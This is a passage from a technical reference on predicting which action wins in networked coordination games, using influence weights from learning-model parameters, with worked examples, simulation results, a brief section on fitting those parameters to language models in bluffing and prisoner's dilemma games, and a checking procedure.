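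Fitted values of λ for five language models in a bluffing game ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. The evidence does not support using these estimates to compare the models' influence, although the two-agent formula would give GPT-4o-mini 1.45 times as much per unit of lean. A fixed tendency to bluff predicted new choices better than the fitted model did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same five models all had fitted values of about zero, although models in that game cooperated about nine times out of ten. A fitted λ near zero can therefore mean that the assumed payoffs explain the choices badly, even when the choices are far from random. Anyone calculating influence in a coordination game should estimate λ in that game, at the payoffs and temperature the agents will use.

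Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to discard the bluffing estimates for two more models. These models had often run out of output tokens and returned empty answers, which the software recorded as a fixed move, so a λ fitted to those records would describe the software's default rather than the model's behavior.

### How learning from forgone payoffs affects influence

The weight on forgone payoffs, η_i, mainly determines how strongly agent i responds to its neighbours. It appears in row i of J, while λ_i and ψ_i appear in column i. To isolate this effect, set l = −h, so that habit disappears. For two agents with equal forgetting rates,

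u₁/u₂ = √[(1 + η₂)λ₁ / ((1 + η₁)λ₂)]

An agent with a higher η has less influence because its lean moves further in response to its partner's choices. If a reinforcement learner (η = 0) and a belief-based learner (η = 1) are equally accurate, the reinforcement learner has √2 (about 1.41) times the influence. The unit doesn't affect this ratio because the agents have the same λ.

This is the largest ratio that η alone can produce in the pair when l = −h. Differences among people may have a smaller effect. Two people with η values of 0.25 and 0.75, on either side of Camerer and Ho's typical estimate, would differ in influence by a factor of only 1.18.

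When h + l is not zero, habit changes the size of the effect. The table shows the reinforcement learner's influence relative to that of an equally accurate belief-based partner with the same forgetting rate.

| h | l | Reinforcement learner's relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.26 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

The reinforcement learner has more influence than its partner as long as h is positive. This advantage grows as habit reinforces existing leanings more strongly.

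Guo notes that neighbours with a high η also tend to increase an agent's influence, because they respond more strongly to what it does. In a larger network with l = −h, the second theorem from Elsner and colleagues implies that when agent i's η rises, at least one neighbour's influence grows by a larger factor than i's own.

To learn from a forgone payoff, an agent has to know or guess what it was. In the coordination game, an agent that knows the payoffs and sees its neighbours' choices can work it out. Ho, Camerer and Wang (2008), in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, studied games in which players knew only the set of payoffs that an unchosen action might have given. They tested three assumptions about how players fill the gap:

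- players use the last payoff they actually received from that action
- they guess the true payoff correctly
- they average the possible payoffs

Each assumption improved the learning model's predictions, but the choice among them affects influence. For example, an agent that reuses an old payoff does not account for a neighbour's latest move having made the other action better, so it responds less to that neighbour than its η implies.

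## Testing the prediction and recognising when it fails

The weighted sum is certain to predict the winner correctly only if agents start close enough to indifference (Guo, Proposition 5). Guo's 100,000 simulations show how accurate it is when agents start further away.

### Guo's simulations

Each simulation used a random network of 100 agents in which any two were linked with probability 0.1, so agents had about ten neighbours on average. Guo redrew any network that was not connected. The payoffs were h = 2 and l = −1 in about half of the runs, and h = 1 and l = −2 in the rest. For each run, Guo chose ranges for ψ and λ between 0.1 and 10 and a range for η between 0 and 1, then drew each agent's parameters from these ranges. The initial leans came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so neither action was favoured at the start.

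All agents came to favour the same action in 98.77% of runs, with C and D winning about equally often. Among the 99.73% of runs in which the leading eigenvalue was positive, the weighted sum correctly predicted the winner about 85% of the time. The prediction was correct in 98% of runs when the initial preferences had a standard deviation below 0.1, but in only about 80% when the standard deviation was near 3.

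Guo's description of the method gives a range of 0.01 to 1 for this standard deviation, but the graph of the results runs to 3. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the standard deviation of 100 draws is rarely more than 20% from the true value. The 85% is an average over whichever range Guo used, so the accuracy at a given standard deviation is more informative.

The initial leans of accurate agents affected the outcome less than those of central agents, and made a clear difference only when the average λ was below 2.5. Guo's explanation is that accurate agents can lead inaccurate ones but have little advantage when everyone is accurate. The way Guo drew the parameters may also have contributed. If the average λ is above 7.5 and no agent's λ exceeds 10, the range must start at about 5 or higher, so no agent is much more than twice as accurate as another. When the average is below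 2.5, some agents can be more than ten times as accurate as others.

Guo compared the weighted sum only with random guessing, which is right half the time. The unweighted average of the leans would be a harder rival to beat. If the leans are independent and normally distributed around zero, two different weighted sums of them have the same sign with probability

1 − arccos(r)/180°

where r is the correlation between the two sums. Suppose the influence weights have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. Then r is 0.89, and the unweighted average predicts the same winner as the weighted sum 85% of the time. If the standard deviation is a third of the mean, they agree 90% of the time. A test of the influence weights should therefore report how often each forecast is right in the cases where they disagree.

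### Strong leans

An agent cannot play D more than 100% of the time, so its effect on its neighbours levels off as its lean grows. *Patterns of Nonlinear Opinion Formation on Networks* (2020) calls this saturation. The influence weights leave it out, because they are calculated as if doubling a lean doubled its effect.

For example, suppose three identical belief-based learners are all neighbours, with ψ = 1, λ = 10 and h − l = 2, so their influence weights are equal. Agent 1 leans towards D three times as strongly as each of the others leans towards C, so the weighted sum is positive and the prediction is D. The table shows what happens in the full dynamics when we multiply all the starting leans by 10 and by 100.

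| Starting leans | Agent 1 starts by playing D | Agents 2 and 3 start by playing D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, −0.01, −0.01 | 57% of the time | 48% of the time | D |
| 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | 95% | 27% | D |
| 3, −1, −1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | C |

In the last row, agent 1 still has the strongest lean, but it is the only agent playing D, while agents 2 and 3 play C. The pulls on agents 2 and 3 nearly cancel out, so their leans fade slowly, while both of them pull agent 1 towards C. Agent 1's lean reaches zero at about t = 0.56, when the other two leans are still about −0.57. Counting initial supporters correctly predicts C here, though it can mislead when agents are nearly indifferent.

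This may also explain why the weighted sum was still right about 80% of the time in Guo's simulations when leans were strong. With a standard deviation of 3 and a λ of 5, about nine in ten agents start by playing their preferred action at least 88% of the time. If the outcome then depended only on which side each agent was on, with the same influence weights, the weighted sum of the leans would correlate at about 0.80 with the weighted count of supporters. The formula above would then give an accuracy of 79%.

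Saturation depends on λq rather than q. Guo's graph groups runs by the spread of q, so it mixes runs with very different degrees of saturation.

Saturation also changes the final pattern of leans. Xing and colleagues show that this pattern is close to the leading eigenvector when the agents' attention to one another is only slightly above the threshold. An earlier paper on networks with two communities, *Learning Communities from Equilibria of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Xing, Bizyaeva and Johansson, 2024), notes that the pattern moves away from eigenvector centrality as attention increases. In the three-agent star, the centre's lean is about a fifth larger than agent 2's in the growing pattern, but slightly smaller at the resting point. Final leans are therefore a poor test of the influence weights, which predict only the winning side.

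### A weighted sum close to zero

To judge whether a weighted sum is close to zero, we can divide its size by the total it would have if all the leans pointed the same way:

margin = |sum of u_i q_i| / (sum of u_i |q_i|)

The margin is 1 if all agents lean the same way and 0 if the two sides balance exactly. In the star example, it is 0.048/0.142, or about 0.34. If each weight is wrong by up to 10%, the sum can change by at most 10% of the denominator, so a margin above 0.1 guarantees that the sign is right. The same holds for errors of up to 10% in the leans.

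Independent initial preferences with a mean of zero largely cancel out in a big group. With 100 agents, as in Guo's simulations, the typical margin is only about 0.1. The simulations were therefore a hard test of the weighted sum, which should do better in groups where influential agents mostly lean the same way.

### Random choices

When agents choose one action at a time, luck in the early choices can outweigh the initial leans. We can estimate the size of this effect for n identical belief-based learners with k neighbours each. Suppose every agent makes a random choice in each time step of length Δ. A neighbour that plays D raises an agent's lean by (h − l)Δ, and one that plays C lowers it by the same amount. Near indifference, each step therefore changes the average lean by a random amount with a standard deviation of (h − l)kΔ/√n. Early changes matter most, because they have longer to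 grow at the rate κ. In total, luck has the same effect as a random change in the average initial lean, with a standard deviation of

(h − l)k √(Δ / (2κn))

Suppose 100 agents have ten neighbours each, with h − l = 2 and ψ = λ = 1, so that κ is 9. If they make 100 choices per unit of time, the standard deviation due to luck is 0.047. If their initial leans are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average initial lean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the weighted sum would predict the winner 57% of the time. With 10,000 choices per unit of time and correspondingly smaller steps, it would be right 86% of the time.

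Weaker initial leans therefore make the straight-line approximation more accurate but luck more important. A larger group helps if its average lean stays the same, because the effect of luck shrinks with √n. Luck also matters more in the formula when κ is close to zero. Bizyaeva and colleagues similarly find that opinions are extremely sensitive to outside inputs near the threshold and robust to small inputs further from it.

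Random choices can disrupt an agreement even after a group has reached it. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents without memory, who take turns responding to their neighbours' current actions using the logit rule. When the two actions are equally good, the long-run probability of any pattern of play is proportional to e^(−βx/2), where x is the number of links between agents playing different actions and β corresponds to λ.

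With β = 2, an agent with one neighbour matches it 73% of the time. In the long run, four agents with the same β all play the same action 55% of the time if they are linked in a ring, and 80% of the time if each is linked to all the others. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, more links make full coordination more likely. These long-run probabilities do not depend on where the agents started, so an initial preference can determine which action a noisy group coordinates on first, but not which it plays in the distant future.

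### Groups that split

Two groups of four agents illustrate how a network can settle into a lasting split. Each agent is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins the two groups. All agents are belief-based learners with ψ = 1 and h − l = 2.

By symmetry, the two agents on the joining link, called the bridge agents, have leans of the same size, and so do the other six. If x is the lean of an ordinary agent and y the lean of the bridge agent in its group, an eigenvector of G satisfies

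- μx = 2x + y
- μy = 3x + y if the groups agree, or μy = 3x − y if they disagree

For agreement, the eigenvalues satisfy μ² − 3μ − 1 = 0, and the positive one is 3.303. For a split, they satisfy μ² − μ − 5 = 0, and the positive one is 2.791. All the other eigenvalues of G are negative.

Each pattern grows at rate λμ − 1, so both can grow if λ is large enough. The split can last only once it is a stable resting point of the full equation, which happens at a slightly higher λ.

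| λ | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Small leans fade |
| 0.30 to 0.36 | Only the pattern of agreement grows |
| 0.36 to 0.39 | The split pattern also grows, but the split is not stable |
| Above 0.39 | The groups can stay split |

Now let λ be 1, and suppose everyone in the first group starts at 0.011 and everyone in the second at −0.009. The weighted sum is positive, so the prediction is D. But the starting leans contain about 11 times as much of the split pattern as of the agreement pattern. Agreement grows at a rate of 2.30 and the split at 1.79, so agreement doesn't catch up before the agents' behaviour starts to saturate at about t = 2.5. The split pattern is then still about three times as strong, and the first group settles on D and the second on C. For agreement to catch up in time, the initial leans would have to be roughly 50 times smaller, about 0.0002. Proposition 5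 is still correct, but here it applies only to agents who are almost perfectly indifferent.

For a split pattern that starts R times as strong as agreement, the agreement pattern has to grow by a factor of

R^(κ₁ / (κ₁ − κ₂))

to catch up, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the two largest growth rates. If R is 10, this factor is about 32,000 for the two groups. In a random network like Guo's, the two largest eigenvalues of G are typically about 11 and 6. If forgetting is slow compared with growth, the factor is then only about 160. This helps to explain why nearly all of Guo's simulated groups agreed, even though several patterns could often grow at once. Networks made up of separate communities may split much more often.

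Gupta, Banavar and Bizyaeva (2025) also find in *Bounds of Validity for Bifurcations of Equilibria* that a small gap between the top two eigenvalues makes local analysis less reliable. They studied the same equation for identical belief-based learners on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Their theorem gives a range around the threshold in which the local analysis is guaranteed to describe the resting points correctly. With ψ = 1 and h − l = 2, the threshold for ten agents in a ring is a λ of 0.5, and the guarantee extends to about 0.6. For ten agents all linked to one another, the threshold is 0.11 and the guarantee extends to about 1.2. The theorem does not cover which starting leans lead to which resting point.

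### Cohesive groups

A split can last if each side has enough links within itself. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. The condition given earlier for a split to be a Nash equilibrium is that both sides are ½-cohesive. If every agent has more than half of its neighbours on its own side, the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any agent would lose by switching. The split in the example above is strict because each bridge agent has three of its four neighbours in its own group and the other agents have all of theirs.

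When all agents are linked to one another, no such split exists, because the agents on both sides cannot all have at least half of their neighbours on their own side. Morris proves that an infinite network always has a split equilibrium under symmetric payoffs if the number of agents within a given number of steps grows slowly enough as the number of steps increases. Grids meet this condition, but branching hierarchies do not.

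Guo shows that belief-based learners can settle arbitrarily close to any strict equilibrium if their memory is long enough or their accuracy high enough. For other learners, the required share of neighbours on an agent's own side becomes

(ηh − l) / ((1 + η)(h − l))

Reinforcement learners need more than 1/3 of their neighbours to match them if h = 2 and l = −1, but more than 2/3 if h = 1 and l = −2. A mild payoff for failing to match therefore lets them stay in some splits that are not Nash equilibria, while a harsh one removes some splits that are. For example, in two triangles joined by a link, each bridge agent has exactly 2/3 of its neighbours in its own triangle. In the harsh case it needs more than that, so the split cannot last in the limit of long memory or high accuracy. The split between the two groups of four can last, because each bridge agent there has 3/4 of its neighbours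 in its own group.

Differences between agents can also cause splits that we could not predict from the network alone. In one of Guo's examples, six belief-based learners play a game in which the actions are not symmetric, and the only pure Nash equilibria are all playing C and all playing D. If one agent forgets 30 times as fast as the others, a third stable outcome appears. Two agents play D almost all the time, the forgetful agent plays it 82% of the time, and the other three almost always play C. The forgetful agent plays C just often enough to keep its neighbour on C. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that different attitudes to risk can also produce a split, even when all agents have the same payoffs and prefer the same shared outcome.

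### A checking procedure

The following checks use the weights and the simulation from the steps at the start of this reference.

1. **Check the strength of the leans.** Calculate λ_i q_i for each agent. If any value is well above 1 in size, saturation may change the outcome.
2. **Calculate the margin.** If it is smaller than the likely percentage error in the weights or leans, make no prediction.
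3. **Compare the two largest growth rates.** If only κ₁ is positive, a lasting split is impossible for belief-based learners, and for others if h + l is not negative. If κ₂ is positive too, the signs in its right eigenvector show which agents are likely to end up on each side. Check whether each side is cohesive enough to last.
4. **Look for further positive growth rates.** A network with several communities can split in more than one way. In simulated networks of 100 nodes, Clark and colleagues found that one or two eigenvectors could miss important divisions between communities.
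5. **Rerun the dynamics at several scales.** Multiply all the initial leans by 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The weighted sum makes the same prediction each time, so any change in the outcome is due to saturation or a split. If the smallest leans still give the wrong winner, try smaller ones before looking for a mistake in the Jacobian.
6. **Flip one agent's lean at a time.** Reversing agent i's lean changes the weighted sum by 2u_i|q_i|, so the predicted winner changes if this agent supported the winner and the change exceeds the size of the original sum. Compare these predictions with new runs. Only the winner's supporters need testing, because the dynamics preserve order and an extra supporter cannot make the winning action lose. In the star, agent 2 is the only initial supporter of C, and flipping its lean makes D win.
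7. **Add random choices.** If the real agents choose one action at a time, repeat the simulation with random choices and the same initial leans. The share of runs that the predicted action wins shows how much luck matters.

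## When one action is better or agents have a permanent bias

Many coordination problems are not symmetric. One technology may work better than another if everyone adopts it, or some agents may have a lasting reason to prefer one option. In either case, leans can change even when everyone is indifferent, so zero is no longer a fixed point and the sign of the weighted sum no longer predicts the winner. The influence weights are still useful if we measure leans from a different point.

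### Risk dominance and efficiency

Guo also analyses games in which all four payoffs differ, such as this one:

| | Neighbour plays C | Neighbour plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays C | z = 4 | y = −2 |
| Agent plays D | x = 1 | w = 2 |

C is the efficient action because agents get a higher payoff when they all play C than when they all play D. D is the risk-dominant action because it has a higher average payoff when the other agent chooses at random (1.5, compared with 1 for C). In general, C is efficient if z > w, and D is risk-dominant if w + x > z + y.

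In this game, D is the better reply to any neighbour that plays D more than 3/7 of the time, so an agent does better with C only if its neighbour plays C more than 4/7 of the time.

### When initial preferences make no difference

Guo's Proposition 2 states that if agents are inaccurate enough or forget fast enough, they all end up favouring the risk-dominant action. This holds on any connected network, for any weights on forgone payoffs and any initial preferences, even if all agents strongly favour the efficient action at first.

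The proof for inaccurate agents is simple. When λ is close to zero, every agent plays each action about half the time, whatever its lean. The lean of an agent with d neighbours then changes at the rate

dq/dt ≈ −ψq + (1 + η)d(w + x − y − z)/4

The last term is positive because D is risk-dominant, so the lean settles at a positive value. Agents who forget quickly also play both actions about equally often, but for a different reason. Their leans stay close to zero because they fade as fast as payoffs build them up.

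Agents that favour D can play it only slightly more than half the time, especially when λ is very small. The preference can also be strong, as in Guo's game with six belief-based learners and asymmetric payoffs. With ψ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the group can settle on either action. If all six forget 30 times as fast, the only stable outcome has them playing D between 82% and 90% of the time.

Other researchers have found that the risk-dominant action also prevails under nearly the opposite assumption, that agents almost always choose the best reply and only rarely make mistakes. In those models, rare mistakes eventually undo any agreement, and the group spends most of its time on the action that is harder to dislodge. In Guo's model, the agents' initial preferences gradually fade instead.

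The result also depends on how agents value payoffs. Guo considers agents who give extra weight to the best payoffs by measuring each payoff from a very low level and raising it to a power above 1. In the game above, suppose agents add 3 to every payoff and square the result. Against a random neighbour, D is then worth (25 + 16)/2 = 20.5 and C is worth (49 + 1)/2 = 25. Inaccurate or forgetful agents of this kind therefore end up favouring the efficient action.

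### Where the unstable point moves

When agents are accurate enough and remember for long enough, both actions can win, and initial leans matter again. Guo illustrates this with two belief-based learners who play the game above with ψ = 0.5 and λ = 1. If the other agent plays D with frequency p, then D pays 1 + p and C pays 4 − 6p. Each agent's lean therefore changes at the rate

dq/dt = −0.5q + 7p − 3

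The two leans must be equal at any fixed point. If agent 1 had the higher lean, agent 2 would be responding to the more frequent D player and would have the higher lean itself, which is a contradiction. Solving 0.5q = 7p − 3 together with the logit rule gives three fixed points:

| Lean of both agents | Frequency of D | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| −5.96 | 0.3% | Stable |
| −0.41 | 40% | Unstable |
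| 8.00 | almost 100% | Stable |

The threshold is −0.41, whereas in the symmetric game it is zero. The agents are identical, so their influence weights are equal, and the prediction depends on whether their average lean is above or below the threshold.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 start with leans of −0.6 and −0.1. Both favour C, but they coordinate on D because their average lean, −0.35, is above the threshold of −0.41. A head count, a plain average and a weighted sum measured from zero would all wrongly predict C. Agent 1's lean rises immediately because agent 2 initially plays D 47.5% of the time, more than the 3/7 above which D is the better reply. Agent 2's lean falls at first and then rises, and by t = 2 both agents favour D. If agent 2 started at −0.3 instead, the average would be −0.45 and they would coordinate on C.

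Guo states in a footnote that agents favour the risk-dominant action at the point that replaces zero. The example contradicts this, because −0.41 is on the side of the efficient action. The same is true for any two identical belief-based learners. When their leans are equal, both change at the rate

−ψq + (w − x + z − y)p − (z − x)

This rate is positive at q = 0 because D is risk-dominant. For positive leans, the S-shaped curve flattens as q rises, so the rate can cross zero only once, from positive to negative. Such a crossing is a stable point, so any unstable point must have a negative lean. Intuitively, C needs an initial lean in its favor to overcome D's advantage.

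The size of this head start depends on accuracy. With ψ still at 0.5, the unstable point moves as follows.

| λ | Lean at the unstable point |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, D always wins |
| 0.5 | −1.48 |
| 1 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.08 |

The efficient action can survive only if λ is above about 0.43. With λ = 4, agents who start at −0.6 and −0.1 settle on C, but the same initial preferences lead to D when λ = 1. If all agents are identical and each has d neighbours instead of one, only λd/ψ matters. It must exceed about 0.87, so having more neighbours makes it easier for the efficient action to survive.

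### Making the prediction on a network

For a larger network, the unstable point q* has a separate entry for each agent. The calculation changes in three places.

1. Find q*. One way is to give all agents the same initial lean, run the full dynamics and narrow down the value at which the winner changes from C to D. A run that starts very close to this value lingers near q* before moving away, and an equation solver can then refine the estimate.
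2. Compute the Jacobian at q* instead of zero. For belief-based learners, the entry for two neighbours is J_ij = λ_j p_j(1 − p_j)(w − x + z − y), where p_j is how often agent j plays D at q*.
3. Weight each agent's distance from the unstable point, so that the prediction is D if the sum of u_i(q_i(0) − q*_i) is positive and C if it is negative.

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is largest when p_j is one half. So at the unstable point, an agent that mostly plays one action affects its neighbours less per unit of lean than an equally accurate agent that is almost undecided. If the network can also settle into a split, there may be several unstable points and no single value at which the winner changes.

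The straight-line approximation is also less accurate than in the symmetric game. The logit curve bends at any lean other than zero, so the first neglected term is quadratic rather than cubic, and halving all the distances from q* divides the error by about four instead of eight.

### How a permanent bias adds up

A permanent bias is a constant b_i added to the rate at which agent i's lean changes. For a belief-based learner, this could be a bonus of b_i per unit of time for playing D, whatever the neighbours do.

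In the symmetric game, let s be the weighted sum of the leans, using the influence weights. Near indifference, s grows at the rate κ, and the biases now add to it:

ds/dt = κs + B, where B = sum of u_i b_i

The solution is

s(t) = (s(0) + B/κ)e^(κt) − B/κ

When κ is positive, the sign of s(0) + B/κ determines which action wins. A permanent bias of b_i therefore has the same effect as adding b_i/κ to agent i's initial lean, and agents have the same relative influence through their biases as through their initial leans.

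In Guo's three-agent star, κ is 0.31, so each unit of bias counts as about 3.3 units of initial lean. The weighted sum of the initial leans was −0.049, which predicted C. Changing the prediction to D takes a bias of about 0.03 on agent 2, 0.05 on the centre or 0.10 on agent 1.

Early bias matters most because it has longer to grow. A bias that lasts only until time T has the same effect as an initial lean of b_i(1 − e^(−κT))/κ. In the star, half of a permanent bias's total effect comes from the first 2.3 units of time. A given bias has less effect on groups that coordinate quickly, because it has less time to act before they settle.

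A difference between the two actions also acts as a bias. In Guo's two-player game, both leans rise at the rate 0.5 when the agents are indifferent, which is a bias of 0.5 towards D. Dividing this bias by 1.25, the leading eigenvalue of the Jacobian at zero, gives D a head start of 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.41. On a network, the bias is proportional to (1 + η_i)d_i, by the formula above for inaccurate agents, so the bias towards the risk-dominant action is strongest for agents with many neighbours and those who consider forgone payoffs.

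### The unfolded pitchfork

*Control of Agreement and Disagreement Cascades with Distributed Inputs* (Bizyaeva, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2021) proves the result mentioned earlier that, near the threshold, the left eigenvector also weights the agents' constant inputs. Its agents differ only in their inputs and respond to their neighbours' total opinion through an S-shaped curve, whereas Guo's agents respond separately to each neighbour's S-shaped behaviour. *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, by Bizyaeva and colleagues, covers a more general version of the model and notes that this difference does not change the qualitative behaviour.

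Close to the threshold, every pattern of opinions except the leading one fades quickly, so a single number m can describe the whole group. It measures how far the group has moved along the leading pattern. After rescaling, it changes at the rate

dm/dt = gm − m³ + B

where g is negative below the threshold and positive above it, and B is again the weighted sum of the inputs.

If B is zero, the only resting point below the threshold is m = 0. Above the threshold, m = 0 becomes unstable, and two stable resting points appear at √g and −√g. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation because a graph of the resting points against g looks like a three-pronged fork.

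If B is positive, the fork splits into two pieces, which is called unfolding. The upper prong joins the handle to form one continuous curve, along which the group moves smoothly from a weak preference for D to a strong one as g rises. The lower prong is now separate, and agreement on C becomes possible only when g exceeds 3(B/2)^(2/3), or about 0.41 when B = 0.1. At that threshold, a stable and an unstable resting point appear together in a saddle-node bifurcation.

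Just above the threshold, therefore, the action a bias favours is the only stable outcome, and initial leans do not matter. Further above, both outcomes are stable, but more of the possible starting points lead to the favoured one. With B = 0.1, a group has to start below about −0.37 to reach C when g is just over 0.41, but only below about −0.10 when g is 1. In Guo's two-player game, agreement on C likewise first becomes possible when accuracy, λ, reaches about 0.43, and it needs less of a head start as λ rises further.

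Inputs that cancel out in the weighted sum leave the fork intact. Bizyaeva and colleagues show this for three agents on a line, with inputs of 0.05 and −0.05 at the two ends. The end agents have equal weights, so B is zero and neither outcome has an advantage. Adding a further input proportional to the agents' centralities unfolds the fork in favour of the positive option.

They also let each agent's attention to its neighbours increase as opinions around it become stronger. If attention starts just below the threshold, weak inputs produce only weak opinions. Stronger inputs can raise attention past the threshold and set off a cascade towards strong opinions throughout the group. In 150,000 simulations of each case, smaller inputs were enough to start a cascade when they were distributed more like the agents' centralities. The proof for cascades is incomplete because it assumes that the eigenvectors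 hardly change as opinions begin to form.

### Biases below the threshold

When κ is negative, initial leans fade completely, but permanent biases still have an effect. Each agent settles on a weak preference that depends on its own bias and those of the agents around it. The left eigenvector no longer gives an agent's influence on the group.

For identical belief-based learners in the symmetric game, setting the rates of change to zero gives

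q = (1/ψ)(I − δG)^(−1)b, where δ = λ(h − l)/(2ψ)

The inverse matrix equals I + δG + δ²G² + …, where the powers of G count walks through the network. An agent's bias affects its own lean directly, its neighbours' leans by a factor of δ, and the leans of its neighbours' neighbours by a factor of δ² for each two-step walk between them. The sum converges when δρ(G) is below 1, which is also the condition for small leans to fade.

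The total effect of one agent's bias on everyone is that agent's Katz–Bonacich centrality. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, calls this total the agent's keyness, in a game where people choose how much effort to make and each person's effort is more productive when their neighbours make more. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) credits Ballester and colleagues (2006) with showing that, below the threshold, such games have a unique equilibrium in which each player's effort equals their Katz–Bonacich centrality. Total effort in these games is linear in each person's private incentive, as *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) points out, so keyness applies to large changes as well as small ones. In Guo's model, it applies only while leans stay small.

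On the nine-leaf star, the threshold is δ = 1/3. The table shows how much one unit of bias adds to the sum of all leans, in units of 1/ψ.

| δ | Bias on the centre | Bias on a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 1.21 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 4.38 | 1.88 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 | 19.47 | 6.84 | 2.85 |

If agents barely respond to one another, an agent's position hardly matters. As δ approaches the threshold, the effects become very large and their ratio approaches 3, the ratio of the eigenvector centralities. Golub explains that this happens on any strongly connected network because very long walks dominate the sum. The left eigenvector is therefore a good guide to the influence of biases above the threshold and just below it, but it overstates the importance of central agents when δ is further below it.

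These results require agents to respond gradually. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) studies games in which people choose only whether to act, and finds that a different measure, the peeling value, determines who acts. This value is based on groups in which every member has at least a given number of neighbours inside the group. In one example network, the agent with the highest peeling value has the second-lowest Bonacich centrality.

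### Large networks and constrained agents

Calculating these weights exactly requires knowing every link in the network, which researchers rarely do for a large population. Xing and colleagues show that the probabilities of links between different kinds of agents can be enough to approximate them. They studied networks in which links form at random with given probabilities, and compared the leading eigenvector of each network with that of an idealised, infinitely large version. The typical difference is proportional to one over the square root of the expected number of neighbours, so quadrupling the number of neighbours roughly halves it.

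In their example, 90% of agents belong to a large community and 10% to a small one. The probability of a link is 0.1 within the large community, 0.5 within the small one and 0.2 between the two. Solving the eigenvector equation gives each member of the small community about 2.2 times the weight of a member of the large one, so the small community has about 19% of the total influence. Giving everyone in the small community a small bias has about a quarter of the effect of giving the same bias to everyone in the large community, which is nine times the size.

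The approximation is good on average across agents, but it can be wrong for a particular agent. It also requires every pair of agents to have some chance of being linked, which rules out a sparse ring with a single hub, where influence is concentrated in a few agents.

Limits on what agents can do may also change whose bias counts. *Constraint-Induced Redistribution of Social Influence in Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Thota and Bizyaeva, 2026) studies agents with opinions on several options at once. In its main case, each agent must keep its opinions on the options in fixed proportions. For example, if a drone cannot carry out ground tasks, its opinion on them is always zero, so an incentive for ground tasks does not affect it.

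Near neutrality, these constraints change the strength of the links. Neighbours with the same proportions influence each other at full strength, while those whose constraints have nothing in common have no influence on each other. Each agent's influence weight is its entry in the leading eigenvector of the reweighted network. On a star, the centre remains the most influential agent, and each leaf's influence depends on how closely its constraint matches the centre's. On a ring, an agent whose constraint differs slightly from everyone else's loses influence, and the agents furthest from it gain the most.

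In a simulation with six agents, changing the constraint of one unbiased agent reversed the network's decision. Agent 1 had a bias of 0.52 towards one outcome, and agent 4 had a bias of 0.42 towards the other. When all the agents had the same constraint, agents 1 and 4 both had a weight of 0.28, and the network chose the outcome agent 1 favoured. Thota and Bizyaeva then changed the constraint of agent 2, which had no bias. The weights of agents 1 and 4 became 0.25 and 0.36, so the weighted sum of the biases changed from about 0.03 to −0.02, and the network chose the outcome agent 4 favoured.

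### How the efficient action can spread

Differences between agents can also help the efficient action overcome its disadvantage. In Guo's game with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and −2, an agent that always chooses the best reply switches from D to C only if fewer than 3/7 of its neighbours play D. An agent with seven neighbours therefore switches only if at least five of them play C. A group of agents playing D can keep playing D if each member has at least 3/7 of its neighbours in the group.

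Guo's Proposition 6 shows that this threshold can double. Suppose the agents who initially favour C are accurate and have long memories, while those who favour D are inaccurate and forgetful. The supporters of D then play D only about half the time, so they give one another little reason to stay with it. An agent with n neighbours that favour D, out of d in total, moves towards C if

n/d < 2(z − x) / (z − x + w − y)

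In the example, the right-hand side is 6/7. An agent with seven neighbours can now switch when only two of them play C. Those two give C a total advantage of 6 (3 each), while the five undecided neighbours give D an average total advantage of 2.5 (0.5 each).

The proposition assumes that agents become more accurate over time and eventually make almost no mistakes. Agents that have switched to C can then become accurate and lead their neighbours to switch too. C can spread to everyone in this way if the initial supporters of D contain no group whose members each have at least 6/7 of their neighbours inside it.

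The proof relies on agent parameters chosen to produce this result. The supporters of C must be accurate from the start, and the remaining supporters of D must stay inaccurate until C reaches them. The proof therefore shows that the efficient action can spread this far, but not that it usually will. According to the first part of the same proposition, other parameters lead everyone to D on any network. For example, if all agents are inaccurate for long enough at the beginning, any initial support for C disappears before they become accurate enough to act on it.

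## Measuring influence by experiment in software agents and people

The influence weights come from a learning rule, which is often unknown. An experimenter can still measure an agent's influence directly by changing something about that agent, running the group again and recording whether the outcome changes.

### Changing a starting lean or fixing behaviour

The experimenter can change an agent's starting lean and then let it learn as usual, or can make it play one action forever, and these two methods can give very different results. In Guo's three-agent star, the original starting leans lead the group to C. The table shows what happens if we change only one agent.

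| Agent | Change in starting lean that makes D win | Winner if the agent always plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.15 | D |
| Agent 1 | 0.34 | D |
| Agent 2 | 0.09 | D |

The change an agent needs is inversely proportional to its influence weight. An experimenter could therefore estimate the weights without a Jacobian. They would find these changes by trial and error, take their inverses and scale the inverses to add up to one. The result would be close to the weights of 0.32, 0.15 and 0.53.

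Fixing an agent's behaviour does not distinguish the three agents. A learner whose lean times accuracy is 0.1 pulls its neighbours only about 5% as hard as an agent that always plays D, and its neighbours can shift its lean. So when everyone else is nearly indifferent, one fixed agent can win from any position. Fixing an agent also removes the effects of its accuracy and forgetting rate, which give agent 2 the largest weight here, and leaves only its position and how strongly its neighbours respond.

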